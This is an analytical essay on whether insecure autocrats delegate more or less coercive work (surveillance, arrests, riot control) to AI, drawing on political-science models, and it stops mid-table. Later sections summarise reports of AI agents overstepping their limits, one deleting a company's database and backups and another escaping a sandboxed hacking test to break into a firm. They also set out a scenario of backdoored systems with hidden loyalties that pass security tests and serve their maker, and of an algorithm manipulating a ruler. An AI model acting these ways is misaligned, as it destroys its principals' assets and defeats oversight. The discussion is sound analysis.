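# Does Regime Insecurity Speed or Slow the Handover of Security Work to AI?

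## What does it mean to delegate security to AI, and what makes a regime insecure?

Autocrats hold power partly by force, which has so far required people such as police to clear protesters, informers to report on soldiers and guards to protect the ruler. These people may shirk, refuse orders or turn on the ruler. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do some of their work, and rulers have to choose how much of it to hand over.

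Suppose a ruler doubts that his police would fire on a crowd, and a supplier offers him cameras, software and robots that would let him control the same streets with fewer officers. If he accepts, fewer people can refuse his orders. But the system may pick out the wrong people or stop doing what he wants, and the engineers or officers who run it may end up controlling it in his place. The question is whether fear of losing power makes him more or less likely to accept.

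A mild version of this offer already exists. Traffic police in Hangzhou, a city in eastern China, have used robots at road junctions since May 2026. LaPresse's *Cina, i robot vigili urbani diventano sempre più "intelligenti"* (2026) reports that the robots have cut the pressure on officers at the main junctions by 30 to 50 per cent in peak hours. However, these robots remind cyclists of the rules, which is very different from facing a crowd.

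Regime insecurity is a ruler's real or perceived risk of losing power. Coercive functions are the work of keeping a regime in power by force or the threat of it: surveillance, policing, arrest, guarding the ruler and military action. A ruler delegates a coercive function to AI by letting a system do part of it that a person would otherwise do.

### Four levels of delegation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) classified automation by the part of a task that the machine takes over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or carrying out the action. Coercion can be divided into similar levels, each of which transfers one more step from people to machines.

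| Level | Who detects | Who decides | Who carries out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI detects | AI | People | People |
| 2. AI recommends | AI | People, on the system's advice | People |
| 3. AI decides, people carry out | AI | AI | People |
| 4. AI decides, machines carry out | AI | AI | Machines |

The Moscow metro's surveillance system is an example of level 1. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) reports that it identified the activist Nikolay Glukhin when he demonstrated alone in 2019, and that he later won a privacy case over it at the European Court of Human Rights. The system only identified him, and officials decided what to do about him.

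At level 2 the software also picks out which cases deserve attention. The Hangzhou robots come close to this. According to Kurir's *Ne pišu kazne i ne hapse, ali sve vide*, the robot gives at least three spoken warnings and then sends a record of the offence to a police centre, where an officer reviews it and decides what to do. The robot has no gun and no power of arrest, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026). The manufacturer says there are nearly 50 of these robots in about eight cities and expects almost 200 by the end of the year.

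China's pandemic "Health Code" is the clearest example of level 3. An app gave each person a colour, and a change of colour could decide whether that person might travel, enter a public place or leave home. People whose code turned red went into quarantine, some with no clear explanation or workable appeal, as Anastasopoulos and Lian recount. But much of the system applied a fixed rule at enormous scale, which is AI only in a loose sense. And in Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. People made that decision and the software relayed it, so what a citizen experiences as level 3 may be a human order.

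Level 4 would be a robot that judges for itself that a crowd has become dangerous and drives it back. The hardware for such robots already exists. NORINCO, a state-owned Chinese arms maker, has built a humanoid robot called Fuxi that can spot suspicious people, copy the movements of a police baton and push people away with a shield. Its developers trained those movements on data from armed police. But nothing NORINCO has shown publicly indicates that Fuxi decides by itself to use force, according to Мінфін's *Китай випробовує гуманоїдних роботів для патрулювання та протидії масовим заворушенням* (2026), which relays the Japanese news agency Kyodo. The company instead advertises that a human operator controls the robot's movements remotely in real time, as People's Daily Online's *NORINCO to debut Fuxi special-purpose humanoid robot* (2026) describes.

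A robot dog from the Chinese company NEXWISE, which can fire a restraining net from five to ten metres, may be close to level 4. People's Daily Online's *Chinese firms showcase robots' potential in aviation, security and military applications* (2026) reports that the company proposes a procedure in which the dog identifies the target, someone controls the launcher remotely and officers deal with the suspect. If software fired the net without the remote operator, the robot would reach level 4, at least for the act of capture.

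By late 2026, autocracies ordinarily use Levels 1 and 2. Level 3 has occurred, most plainly in the pandemic controls. No autocracy is publicly known to have let machines both decide on force and apply it against its own population, though a secret programme could exist. Plans go further than current practice. The Star's *From dance floor to war* (2026) reports that Chinese military researchers are modelling humanoid robots in an urban assault force. Police authorities describe their patrol robots as help for officers, not replacements, according to NDTV Profit's *Robots Join China's Police Force As Autonomous Machines Take On Street Patrols*. These assurances are weak evidence of what the same authorities would do in an emergency.

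Each level offers something different to a ruler who doubts his police. At levels 1 and 2, he may learn earlier who is organising a protest and arrest them before a crowd forms, but once it has formed he still needs officers who will act. At level 3, AI identifies whom to seize, but officers can still choose not to act. Only level 4 removes the person who could refuse. Remote-controlled robots such as Fuxi fall outside these levels because people make the decisions and the machine carries them out. This arrangement may appeal to a nervous ruler because he needs fewer operators, can choose them for loyalty and can keep them far from the crowd.

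### Three sources of insecurity

A ruler can lose power to protesters, to his own circle or to a foreign state. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, compiled a data set of the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 and recorded how each collapse came about: a lost election, a coup, a popular uprising, an insurgency, a foreign invasion or a change of rules by the elite. Mass unrest is the most visible of these dangers, and better surveillance has not ended it. In Nepal and Bangladesh, young protesters with smartphones forced leaders from office, as Feldstein and Joshi (2026) recall in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*.

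Elite rivals are harder to see and can remove a ruler while leaving everything else in place. Geddes and colleagues find that only about 45 per cent of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War also ended the regime. In military dictatorships, a leader has about a 16 to 20 per cent chance of losing power in any given year, while the regime has about a 13 per cent chance of ending. A ruler's interests can therefore differ from those of his regime. A party or junta may be content with a security system that would work just as well for the next leader, but such a system offers the present leader little reassurance.

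Foreign states threaten rulers by invading, or by arming or sheltering their opponents. The three dangers, from foreign states, the public and the ruler's own elites, also reinforce one another. Tunisia's dictator, Zine Ben Ali, fled in January 2011 after weeks of protest, and military and civilian elites who had supported him then helped to move the country towards democracy. Whether protesters or his own allies brought him down depends partly on which week one looks at.

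A ruler acts on the danger he perceives, which may differ a good deal from the danger he is in. Citizens who fear punishment feign loyalty, which can mislead him about how much discontent there is. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that local authorities may also hide incidents when the leadership demands stability, or inflate threats to look zealous when it demands vigilance. Surveillance software inherits these distortions from citizens and officials because it learns from their behaviour and reports. Researchers can count protests and coup attempts, but it is harder to measure how insecure a ruler feels, since he may panic over a plot that does not exist or feel safe a month before he falls.

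### The agency problem and coup-proofing

Social scientists say a ruler has an agency problem with his police when he cannot get them to do what he wants because he cannot fully observe or trust them. Part of the problem is effort. An informer can invent reports, and a patrol can stay in its van. Loyalty under strain is the more dangerous part, because the ruler learns about it only when it is too late to correct. An officer who has obeyed for twenty years may still refuse to shoot, especially if he thinks his colleagues will refuse too and the next government will put those who obeyed on trial. AI offers two remedies. Monitoring uses AI to watch the human subordinates, for instance by checking patrols against location data or searching officers' messages for signs of disaffection. Substitution uses AI to do their work, so the ruler needs fewer of them. Both leave him with a smaller agency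 problem of the same kind, since people have to build, set and maintain the system, and he cannot fully observe them either.

Coup-proofing, the older answer to the same distrust, means arranging the security forces so that none of them can seize power. A ruler may split the forces into separate commands, rotate officers before they build a following, or set one armed body against another. *Coup-proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) traced such policies in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria, where rulers relied on groups with special loyalties to them, built militaries parallel to the regular army and set up internal security agencies. Erica De Bruin, a political scientist at Hamilton College, studies counterbalancing, in which the ruler divides coercive power among several overlapping forces, including republican guards and secret police outside the army's chain of command, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing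 How to Prevent Coups d'État* quotes her. Using data on security forces across countries and sixteen case studies, her *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) found that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed, chiefly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist the plotters, and much less by making it hard for forces to coordinate. But the army may retaliate against a ruler who sets up rivals to it, which is the starting point of *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025). Coup-proofing can also weaken an army in battle and give security forces reasons to repress civilians, according to other scholars' findings that De Bruin cites in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions*.

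An AI system under the palace's direct control is only partly comparable to counterweights of this sort. If De Bruin is right about the mechanism, a presidential guard protects the ruler because its members stand to lose from a coup. An AI system has no such stake and carries out the orders of whoever controls it.

### Personalist and institutionalised autocracies

Autocracies differ in how much others can constrain the ruler. In a personalist regime, one leader controls appointments, policy and the security services, with little check from a party or an army. In an institutionalised autocracy, a party, army or ruling family constrains the leader through its rules and governing bodies. The main type is the party-based regime.

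The distinction draws on the standard classification by Geddes and colleagues, who sort regimes by who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security apparatus. A regime is a dominant-party dictatorship if a ruling party has this control, a monarchy if a royal family does, and a military regime if the officer corps does as an institution. It is personalist if control lies with a narrower group around one man, whether or not he wears a uniform. The classification also allows for hybrids of the party, military and personalist types, and for two rarer forms. In oligarchies, competitive elections exclude most of the population, and under indirect military rule, officers limit what elected politicians may do. A rival data set instead counts every dictator who has ever worn a uniform as military, so it groups a general who rules alone with a junta chairman whose colleagues can dismiss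 him.

Personalist rulers have more to fear from losing power than leaders of dominant-party regimes. After their fall, 69 per cent of them faced exile, prison or death, compared with 37 per cent of dominant-party leaders. Even when democracy followed, only 36 per cent of personalist leaders escaped such a fate, compared with 80 per cent of those from party-based regimes. Geddes and colleagues attribute this to personalist regimes leaving behind no party or professional army that could protect the former leader or enforce a promise of immunity. The same objective risk of ouster should therefore weigh more heavily on a personalist ruler, but whether this changes how much he delegates to AI is an empirical question.

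The classification's data stop in 2010, before most of the technology existed, and regimes have changed since. The coders also considered who controls the security apparatus when deciding whether a regime was personalist, so a finding that personalist rulers keep security systems in their own hands would be partly true by definition. A finding about how much they let those systems decide would not have this problem.

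### Two expectations

Insecurity may speed delegation, because a ruler who fears his own forces will accept a flawed system to depend on them less. It may instead slow delegation, because a ruler with no margin for error is least able to risk a system that fails, exceeds its authority or is controlled by someone else.

A threatened ruler would be evidence that insecurity speeds the handover if he moved up the levels of delegation sooner or further than comparable rulers who feel safe, and did so in the functions where he most doubts his people. For example, he might let software order arrests without review after a mutiny, or replace guards with machines after a failed coup. Evidence that insecurity slows the handover would be a threatened ruler who could use such a system but kept people in charge, who restored human sign-off during a crisis, or who bought street cameras while keeping automated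 systems away from the palace guard.

Purchases alone, including the Chinese police procurement that researchers have studied most closely, are not enough to decide between the two. A camera network is level 1 equipment, and a ruler can buy it while refusing to let machines make any decisions. A general rise in digital repression is also weak evidence. Feldstein and Joshi report that the average country's digital repression score rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, but the increase included the United States, Argentina and Italy as well as Russia and Myanmar, and they cite the falling cost of running AI models as one reason the tools have spread. Secure governments buy cheap tools too, so a ruler's purchases have to be compared with what he would have bought anyway. Inaction is just as hard to interpret. A ruler who hands over nothing in a crisis may distrust the machines, or he may lack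 the money, supplier or time.

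## Why might a threatened ruler hand more coercion to machines?

Insecurity may speed the handover because a threatened ruler may be unable to count on the people he already employs. He can normally tolerate some who are lazy or disloyal, but in a crisis he needs nearly all of them to act at once, just when they have the most reason not to.

### How security forces fail in a crisis

Some officers shirk by reporting for duty but keeping away from the confrontation, or by waiting to see who will win. Some defect to the protesters, a rival or a foreign state, taking their weapons and information with them. Others stay at their posts but refuse one particular order, usually the order to shoot. A ruler may never detect the shirking, but he will notice a refusal, and so will every other unit.

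East Germany in 1989 is a well-known example. Its secret police, the Stasi, had grown throughout the 1980s into the largest in the world relative to population. On 8 October 1989, with protests spreading, the country's leader Erich Honecker and his security minister Erich Mielke ordered the Stasi to carry out "Plan X", a state of emergency in which it would arrest large numbers of people and hold them indefinitely. The local Stasi offices ignored the order to begin the arrests (Dragu and Gieczewski 2024, *Strength in Numbers?*, citing an earlier history). The Stasi had planned these arrests in advance, so its officers had the information they needed but did not act on it.

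The case is a limited argument for machines. Honecker's party colleagues removed him ten days later, before the Berlin Wall opened. Obedient machines might have made the arrests, but they would not have stopped the party leadership from replacing him.

Dragu and Gieczewski use a formal model to explain why a large security budget may buy little protection. A ruler gives his security chief a budget B. She spends an amount S on protecting the regime and keeps the rest for herself, and the ruler can neither observe nor punish her choice. The regime survives with probability αS, where α measures how effective the service is. If the regime falls, the chief loses a share γ of what she has kept and saves the remainder, perhaps because it is abroad. She therefore chooses S to maximise (B − S)(1 − γ + γαS), which gives

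S = B/2 − (1 − γ)/(2αγ), or zero if that is negative.

Even a chief who would lose everything if the regime collapsed (γ = 1) spends only half the budget on protection, because she protects the regime only to keep what she has taken from it. With a budget of 0.6 and α = 1, she spends 0.30. She would spend 0.175 if she could keep a fifth of her gains after a collapse, and nothing if she could keep three-eighths or more.

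In the model γ is fixed, but a crisis could plausibly lower it. Officers who see the regime weakening move money abroad or make terms with the opposition, which gives them less reason to defend the ruler. The model deals with embezzlement rather than refusal to fire on a crowd, but an officer who refuses to fire makes a similar calculation about what he will have left if the regime falls anyway.

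### Why weak rulers choose weak subordinates

A ruler could try to avoid such failures by appointing more competent subordinates, but they could overthrow him, and subordinates who could not are less useful to him. Political scientists call this the loyalty-competence trade-off. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin were the first to model it for autocracies, according to the political scientist Scott Gehlbach.

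In *Dictators and their Viziers*, Egorov and Sonin (2011) consider a dictator who relies on a vizier, or chief minister, to protect him from plotters. A competent vizier is better at telling a dangerous plotter from a hopeless one, which makes him useful but also means he knows when treason would benefit him. A mediocre vizier is more likely to side with a plotter who fails.

As an invented example, suppose half of all plotters are strong, and the vizier gains 10 by joining a strong one and loses 20 by joining a weak one. If he cannot tell them apart, he expects to lose 5 by treason, so he stays loyal. If he can tell them apart, he joins every strong plotter and stays loyal only against weak ones, when the ruler hardly needs him.

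Rewards and threats do not solve this, because the dictator can punish a traitor only if he survives the treason. His threats are therefore weakest against the plots most likely to succeed. Egorov and Sonin conclude that rulers give up competence for loyalty, and that weak and vulnerable rulers are especially likely to do so. Their conclusion describes a mechanism rather than a measured effect. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of them later called their model a "toy model", good for a rough idea of how things work but often impractical for precise forecasts. Gehlbach is now working with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja on a model in which the subordinate can also try to take the ruler's place, which would make his ability dangerous even when no outside plotter is trying to win him over.

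A capable AI system with no ambitions would remove the ruler's trade-off between competence and loyalty in choosing a vizier. A competent vizier's judgement threatens the ruler only because the vizier has interests of his own and can sell that judgement to someone else. Software that could rank plotters by strength, and had nothing to gain from any of them, would be as skilled as a competent vizier and as loyal as a mediocre one. Weak rulers would gain most, because they have given up the most competence for loyalty. However, the people who run the system would also have to lack ambitions, and a ruler's dependence on his engineers is a reason to hesitate.

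### Monitoring and substitution

For some time, scholars have expected AI to help autocrats deal with disloyal subordinates. Steven Feldstein argued in an earlier article that AI "helps solve principal-agent loyalty problems", and listed this among its main advantages for autocratic leaders. In 2026, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security technologist Bruce Schneier argued in Foreign Affairs that AI could do this both by monitoring subordinates, which would deter shirking, and by replacing them.

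Monitoring software can compare records to flag an official whose spending has changed or who has started to meet different people, without relying on an informant who has his own reasons to lie. *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (Nagawa 2026) argues that officials have been able to resist abuses of power because politicians could not fully observe what those officials wanted or did. States now collect more data on their own staff, and AI tools can merge records that used to sit in separate systems, so leaders can identify and punish large numbers of people they consider disloyal. Nagawa writes about civil servants, and China has already run a system of this kind on its officials. A ruler could also use the method on the security forces, to find the police district that has stopped making arrests or the colonel whose family has moved its savings abroad. In Dragu and Gieczewski's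 model, the security chief can keep so much of the budget because the ruler cannot see what she spends, and monitoring would make that spending easier to see.

Substitution goes further, and the clearest examples come from outside the security services. Margarita Simonyan, the head of the Russian state broadcaster RT, has said that some of its presenters are not real people, and that such presenters need no salary and will not be arrested. They will also never protest on air, as Marina Ovsyannikova did in 2022 when she walked on to a live Russian state television news broadcast with an anti-war sign. Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace about half of the country's officials, and in 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. These are statements of ambition,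 and reading the news or processing permits is very different from dispersing a crowd.

Inside the security services, machines have mainly taken over desk work. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* reports an announcement by Alexander Bastrykin, the head of Russia's Investigative Committee, that its investigators now use software to search terabytes of video and have identified hundreds of suspects this way. The saving in labour is believable, though Bastrykin has an interest in praising his own agency's project. According to a 2020 article in Foreign Affairs, digital surveillance rivals or improves on the methods of East Germany's Stasi with far fewer resources, because the state doesn't have to pay people to read text messages or follow people around. A ruler who automates this work needs fewer informers and analysts, and so has fewer people to distrust.

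Monitoring is easier to hand to machines today than riot control. It relies largely on records that states already hold, it needs only the first two levels of delegation, and an official can check a doubtful result before anyone acts on it. Replacing a riot squad would take machines that can move through a hostile crowd, pick out the right people and keep working while the crowd tries to break them. A ruler can also introduce automated monitoring one department at a time, whereas a partly automated riot squad would still depend on its human members.

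But monitoring can only measure disobedience once it is general, which is the situation that worries a threatened ruler most. Monitoring works by letting him punish the few who disobey, and somebody has to carry out the punishment. With better monitoring, Mielke might have learned within the hour which Stasi offices were ignoring his order. But he would have needed other officers to remove the commanders of those offices, and these officers had received the same order and could see that their colleagues were not obeying it. Monitoring may prevent such a situation if it exposes disaffection months earlier.

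### Who makes the arrests?

*Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) similarly argues that AI surveillance gives autocrats unprecedented powers to watch people, but that "seeing is not enforcing". Autocrats still rely on coercion, and the people who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey. The "last mile" is the gap between identifying someone and jailing them. The events of October 1989 fit this argument well, since the Stasi had its plans ready and nobody executed them.

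Surveillance may still reduce the force a ruler needs. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026) describes two Russian cases. A 15-year-old girl in Stavropol Krai was sentenced to 70 hours of compulsory labour for writing the surname "Navalny" on a bus stop. A pensioner in Astrakhan wrote "No to War" on buildings in marker, and received three years of restricted freedom after officials identified the pensioner from surveillance footage. Global Voices argues that the state has less need to display force once citizens know it can trace them afterwards.

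Neither case put much strain on the police. Officers who arrest one teenager or one pensioner afterwards face no crowd and little risk, and few would refuse. Surveillance can replace a single dangerous confrontation with many small arrests that officers are willing to make. Lian's objection is strongest when this fails and a large crowd gathers anyway. That can still happen because, as Feldstein and Joshi point out, AI also gives activists tools to organise and resist.

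The last-mile problem gives rulers a reason to want machines that can enforce as well as see. Each improvement in detection produces more names, and if the number of reliable officers stays the same, those officers become the bottleneck. But a ruler can also pay a small loyal unit very well, bring in men from a distant province who have no relatives in the crowd, or rely on early arrests so that he seldom has to confront a crowd. Surveillance lowers the demand for robots if early arrests work consistently. If they usually work but sometimes fail, the ruler faces rarer but more dangerous crises, for which his officers have had little practice.

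A threatened ruler might replace officers with AI to remove their chance to refuse orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), a paper on how people could lose influence as institutions stop needing their labour, argues that automating the security forces takes away their discretion to disobey. The possibility that soldiers will refuse to fire gives ordinary people some influence over the state, even if no soldier ever refuses, because the ruler has to consider it before giving the order. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) likewise treats the automation of discretion as one of the main ways highly capable AI could upset the balance between state power and individual liberty. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* adds that after a coup, a ruler could use AI to replace even the loyal supporters who helped him take power.

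These writers mean their arguments as warnings, but a threatened ruler could read them as a list of benefits. He would get the full benefits only at level 4, because at level 3 the Stasi's local offices could have ignored a computer as easily as they ignored Mielke. If the machines were remote-controlled, each operator's refusal would disable a larger part of the force.

### Do insecure rulers want automation more than secure ones?

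Much of the argument so far applies to every autocrat. A ruler with no serious rivals also dislikes paying officers who don't patrol, and would also welcome a brilliant general with no political ambitions. Feldstein and Joshi credit AI with scale, speed and efficiency, which any government might want. Showing that insecurity speeds delegation requires explaining why these benefits grow as the ruler's position weakens.

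Egorov and Sonin's model explains part of this. In it, vulnerable rulers are the most inclined to appoint mediocre people, and their threats are less credible because they may not last long enough to act on them. A ruler does not need to threaten a machine, and one who may not last the year might also care less about what it does in five years.

Dragu and Gieczewski's formula allows a rougher test of the same idea. Suppose an automated force spent the whole budget of 0.6 on protection and was as effective as people per unit spent. With α at 1, the regime would survive with probability 0.6. Under a human chief who would lose everything in a collapse, the probability is 0.30, so the machines add 0.30. Under a chief who could save a fifth of her gains, it is 0.175, so the machines add 0.425. The ruler therefore gains more from replacing his own people when they depend less on his survival.

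Suppose the same chief faces a stronger opposition, so that each unit of spending buys half as much protection. With α at 0.5, the chief who could save a fifth of her gains cuts her spending from 0.175 to 0.05, and the regime survives with probability 0.025. Machines would raise this to 0.3, which is twelve times as high, but the gain of 0.275 is smaller than the 0.425 they added when the opposition was weaker. An overwhelming threat therefore sharply reduces human protection but also reduces the gain from using machines.

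So the argument shows not only that all autocrats like automation, but also that those who doubt their own forces should want machines more than those who trust theirs. It is much less clear that facing a stronger opponent should make a ruler with loyal forces want machines more. The argument also assumes that the machines work perfectly and obey only the ruler, and a ruler who doesn't assume this might reach the opposite conclusion.

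China's army shows how hard it is to apply this to a real ruler. By January 2026, five of the six men Xi Jinping had appointed in 2022 to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, were gone. *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, in War on the Rocks, attributes both these purges and the army's enthusiasm for AI to Xi's distrust of his officers, and presents the machines as a way to compensate for commanders he doesn't trust. This is close to what Egorov and Sonin would lead one to expect from a ruler who has sacrificed competence for loyalty and wants that competence back.

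However, the link between the purges and the technology is an interpretation. An army preparing to fight a foreign power would want AI whatever its leader thought of his generals. It is also uncertain whether Xi is insecure, since a ruler who can remove so many senior commanders without visible resistance may be in a strong position. And the army's official newspaper has moved towards keeping decisions with humans. A keyword search of its articles found that those placing final authority over AI-enabled operations with a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while those mentioning AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513. The newspaper prints what the Central Military Commission authorises, so the count reflects the army's public position and not what its officers believe or what Xi intends.

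## Why might a threatened ruler hold back?

A ruler has reason to doubt that an AI system will work well and obey only him. Engineers may take control of it, a foreign supplier may switch it off, and it may exceed its orders or pick out the wrong people. These risks should make a threatened ruler more cautious than a secure one only if they grow as his position weakens or he is less able to survive them.

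### Capture by engineers

Monitoring and substitution both reduce the number of people a ruler depends on, but not to zero. Gunitsky and Schneier argue that the ruler then depends on the engineers and data scientists who build, maintain and retrain the systems, whom they call digital praetorians after the Roman guard that protected emperors and later auctioned the empire. An engineer who maintains a surveillance system can influence which threats it flags, whom the police arrest and what information reaches the ruler. The ruler may not notice, because he cannot judge technical work.

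A threatened ruler might hold back because the engineers who run AI security systems could help a challenger seize power. In June 2023, when the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin sent his men towards Moscow, Vladimir Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. A future ruler might rely on software that sorts intercepted messages and filters camera feeds. Engineers who had made a deal with the challenger could delay the software's alerts by a few hours, and the delay would look like a fault.

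Suppose a ruler has 10,000 police officers, each with a 1 per cent chance of turning against him in a crisis. If they decide independently, he loses about 100 of them and can still control the streets. If he relies instead on five equally loyal engineers to run an AI system, the chance that at least one turns is about 5 per cent, and one may be enough to disable the whole system. He has exchanged a small, predictable loss for an unlikely but much larger one. The example understates the risk from the police, because refusals can spread from unit to unit. But it also understates the risk from the engineers if their loyalty falls with the ruler's prospects. Like the security chief in Dragu and Gieczewski's model, they have less reason to protect a regime they expect to fall. They can also find work abroad more easily than a secret policeman can.

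A ruler can pay and watch five people far more easily than 10,000, and Russia's treatment of its IT workers in 2022 suggests what keeping them might take. When specialists began to leave after the invasion of Ukraine, the government deferred conscription for tech workers, exempted their firms from taxes and subsidised their mortgages. When Putin ordered mobilisation seven months later, many IT workers received waivers. Gunitsky argues that such measures are broad because a regime cannot know in advance which engineers it will need and cannot train replacements quickly, so it has to keep the whole pool. However, banks and telephone networks need these people too, and the measures would have made sense in a country with no AI surveillance. Russia also offered its engineers benefits instead of reducing its dependence on them, so the episode is better evidence that rulers depend on engineers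 than that this dependence makes them hold back from handing security work to AI.

Watching the engineers would not protect a ruler if the system itself were secretly loyal to someone else. Forethought warns that whoever builds an advanced AI system could give it such a loyalty. The system would behave normally and pass its security tests, then serve its maker when he needed it. This could do more damage than a single human spy, because an entire AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems. The head of an AI project could also direct his systems to build the loyalty into their successors without any other human knowing. Government officials or foreign adversaries might also plant hidden loyalties, although Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects the greatest risk.

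Forethought's forecast concerns future AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning, so it has little bearing on today's camera networks. Forethought recommends that developers audit the models, their training data and the code that trains them, and that governments buy critical systems from several independent providers, but both remedies are hard for an autocrat. A ruler who orders an audit needs auditors with the same skills as the people he suspects, and he cannot judge their work either. Buying from several providers resembles coup-proofing by counterbalancing and has similar drawbacks, since he must pay for overlapping systems and keep more engineers loyal.

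### Dependence on foreign suppliers

Few autocracies can build the most advanced AI at home, so most have to rent it or adapt what others have built. The United Arab Emirates, for example, plans to automate half of its federal government, but two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, are to operate its flagship AI data centre in Abu Dhabi.

In June 2026 the United States showed how quickly it could interrupt such an arrangement. The American company Anthropic released its model Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the government ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and a more powerful model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security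 concern, and the company had to disable both models for all its customers to comply. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the suspension also cut off customers who rented the models through partner platforms such as Amazon's cloud service. The government was concerned that users could get round Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. Washington let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again after about two weeks and lifted the controls altogether on 30 June, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, so foreign customers waited longest.

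The order matters here as a precedent, although it covered general-purpose models and was not aimed at autocrats in particular. Export controls have traditionally governed transfers of sensitive technology, but the Commerce Department stretched them to cover the mere use of a model, as Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) explains. A ruler keeps the foreign rifles he bought before an embargo, but he needs the supplier's continuing permission to use a rented model that runs on someone else's computers. Three weeks without the model would be an inconvenience in a quiet year, but could be much more serious during protests like those in Tunisia, where Ben Ali lost power within weeks.

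He could instead run a model on his own machines. Chinese developers publish many of their models openly, so anyone can take the code and modify it, as Global Voices describes. No foreign government can remotely withdraw a copy that a ruler already holds. Russia also offers its models to other countries, but they lag behind Chinese and American ones. The ruler still needs chips, and The Insider reports that Russia and North Korea have to import them through semi-legal schemes and pay a premium. He also needs engineers at home to adapt and maintain the model, so he can reduce his dependence on foreigners partly by depending more on his own specialists, which increases the danger of capture.

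Some rulers may prefer to use foreigners for security work. Byzantine emperors kept a Varangian Guard of northern European soldiers, and in 2011 the crown prince of Abu Dhabi hired the American security contractor Erik Prince to build a foreign battalion that could put down internal revolts. Bahrain recruits much of its police force from Pakistan. These recruits have no local following and no relatives in rival factions, so they are poor partners for a domestic coup. An American company that runs a ruler's AI may also be a poorer partner for a coup than engineers whose families belong to the country's elite.

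But an American company also answers to American law, and its government may want something from the ruler, whereas the Varangians, far from home, depended on the emperor for their pay and protection. Renting from abroad therefore suits a ruler who fears his own elite more than the supplier's government. A ruler who expects trouble from Washington would be relying on the state that threatens him for part of his security.

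### Loss of control

A system could also fail the ruler without interference from an engineer or foreign government. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that dictators are badly equipped for this because they control people largely through terror. An official who disobeys can lose his job, his freedom or his family's safety, but these threats don't work on an algorithm. Veitch makes a similar point about law, that autonomous AI is not "susceptible to sanctions", and argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that authoritarian states are just as vulnerable to this as democracies.

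Harari adds that AI could take power more easily in a dictatorship, where it would need to win over only one man, than in a democracy, where courts, a legislature and the press could all object. He imagines a security algorithm waking a dictator at night to warn him that his defence minister is about to kill him. The dictator must decide whether to let it kill the minister first. If he refuses, he may be dead by morning, but if he agrees, he may have killed his most loyal supporter. Agreeing would also make the next warning harder to refuse, because he would have one fewer person to consult. The algorithm would in effect be choosing the orders he gives.

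An insecure ruler is especially vulnerable to such deception because he already suspects his minister, has little time to check and believes that a single mistake could kill him. But human intelligence chiefs can deceive a ruler in the same way, and they have ambitions of their own. A ruler can also control software in some ways that he can't control people, such as by testing it repeatedly, restricting what it may do or running an older version. Harari's argument is strongest where the ruler relies on the system so heavily for his security that he no longer dares to turn it off.

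In 2026, AI developers disclosed several cases in which their agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, went beyond what the developers had authorised. Schneier and a co-author (2026) describe some of the year's failures in *Essays*. In April, an agent doing a routine job at a company deleted the company's database and all its backups while trying to solve a problem it had run into. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model that was meant to take a hacking test in an isolated environment reached the internet and broke into another company. Both agents were pursuing the tasks people had given them, but by means those people had not intended.

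An autocrat's instructions could go wrong in the same way. If he told a system to reduce the number of reported disturbances, it might do so by suppressing the reports. Human officials already do this, but they can guess when the ruler would want to know the truth. The danger also depends on the level of delegation. A system that only flags faces for an officer to check can do little beyond its authority, whereas one that can issue arrest orders or direct machines could do serious harm before anyone stopped it. A ruler who fears losing control therefore has reason to stay at the first two levels, but not to avoid AI altogether.

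Autocratic governments may not see the danger this way. Ben Buchanan, who advised the White House on AI, warns in GZERO Media's *Can the US beat China at AI?* that China may be dangerously overconfident in its ability to control the technology. He is an American arguing that the United States should stay ahead, and outsiders can't easily verify how confident Chinese leaders are. If he is right, the 2026 incidents may have restrained those leaders less than the seriousness of the incidents would suggest.

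### Errors and the calibration dilemma

Even an obedient system controlled by the right people can make mistakes. Anastasopoulos and Lian say that anyone who uses software to predict who is dangerous faces a "calibration dilemma". The software gives each person a score, and someone has to choose the score above which the police act. Lowering that threshold catches more opponents but also more innocent people, who may then become opponents, while raising it spares innocent people but misses real threats.

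The dilemma is severe because real threats are rare. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, with 99 per cent accuracy. Suppose this means that it flags 99 per cent of the real threats and clears 99 per cent of everyone else:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | About 10 | About 0 | 10 |
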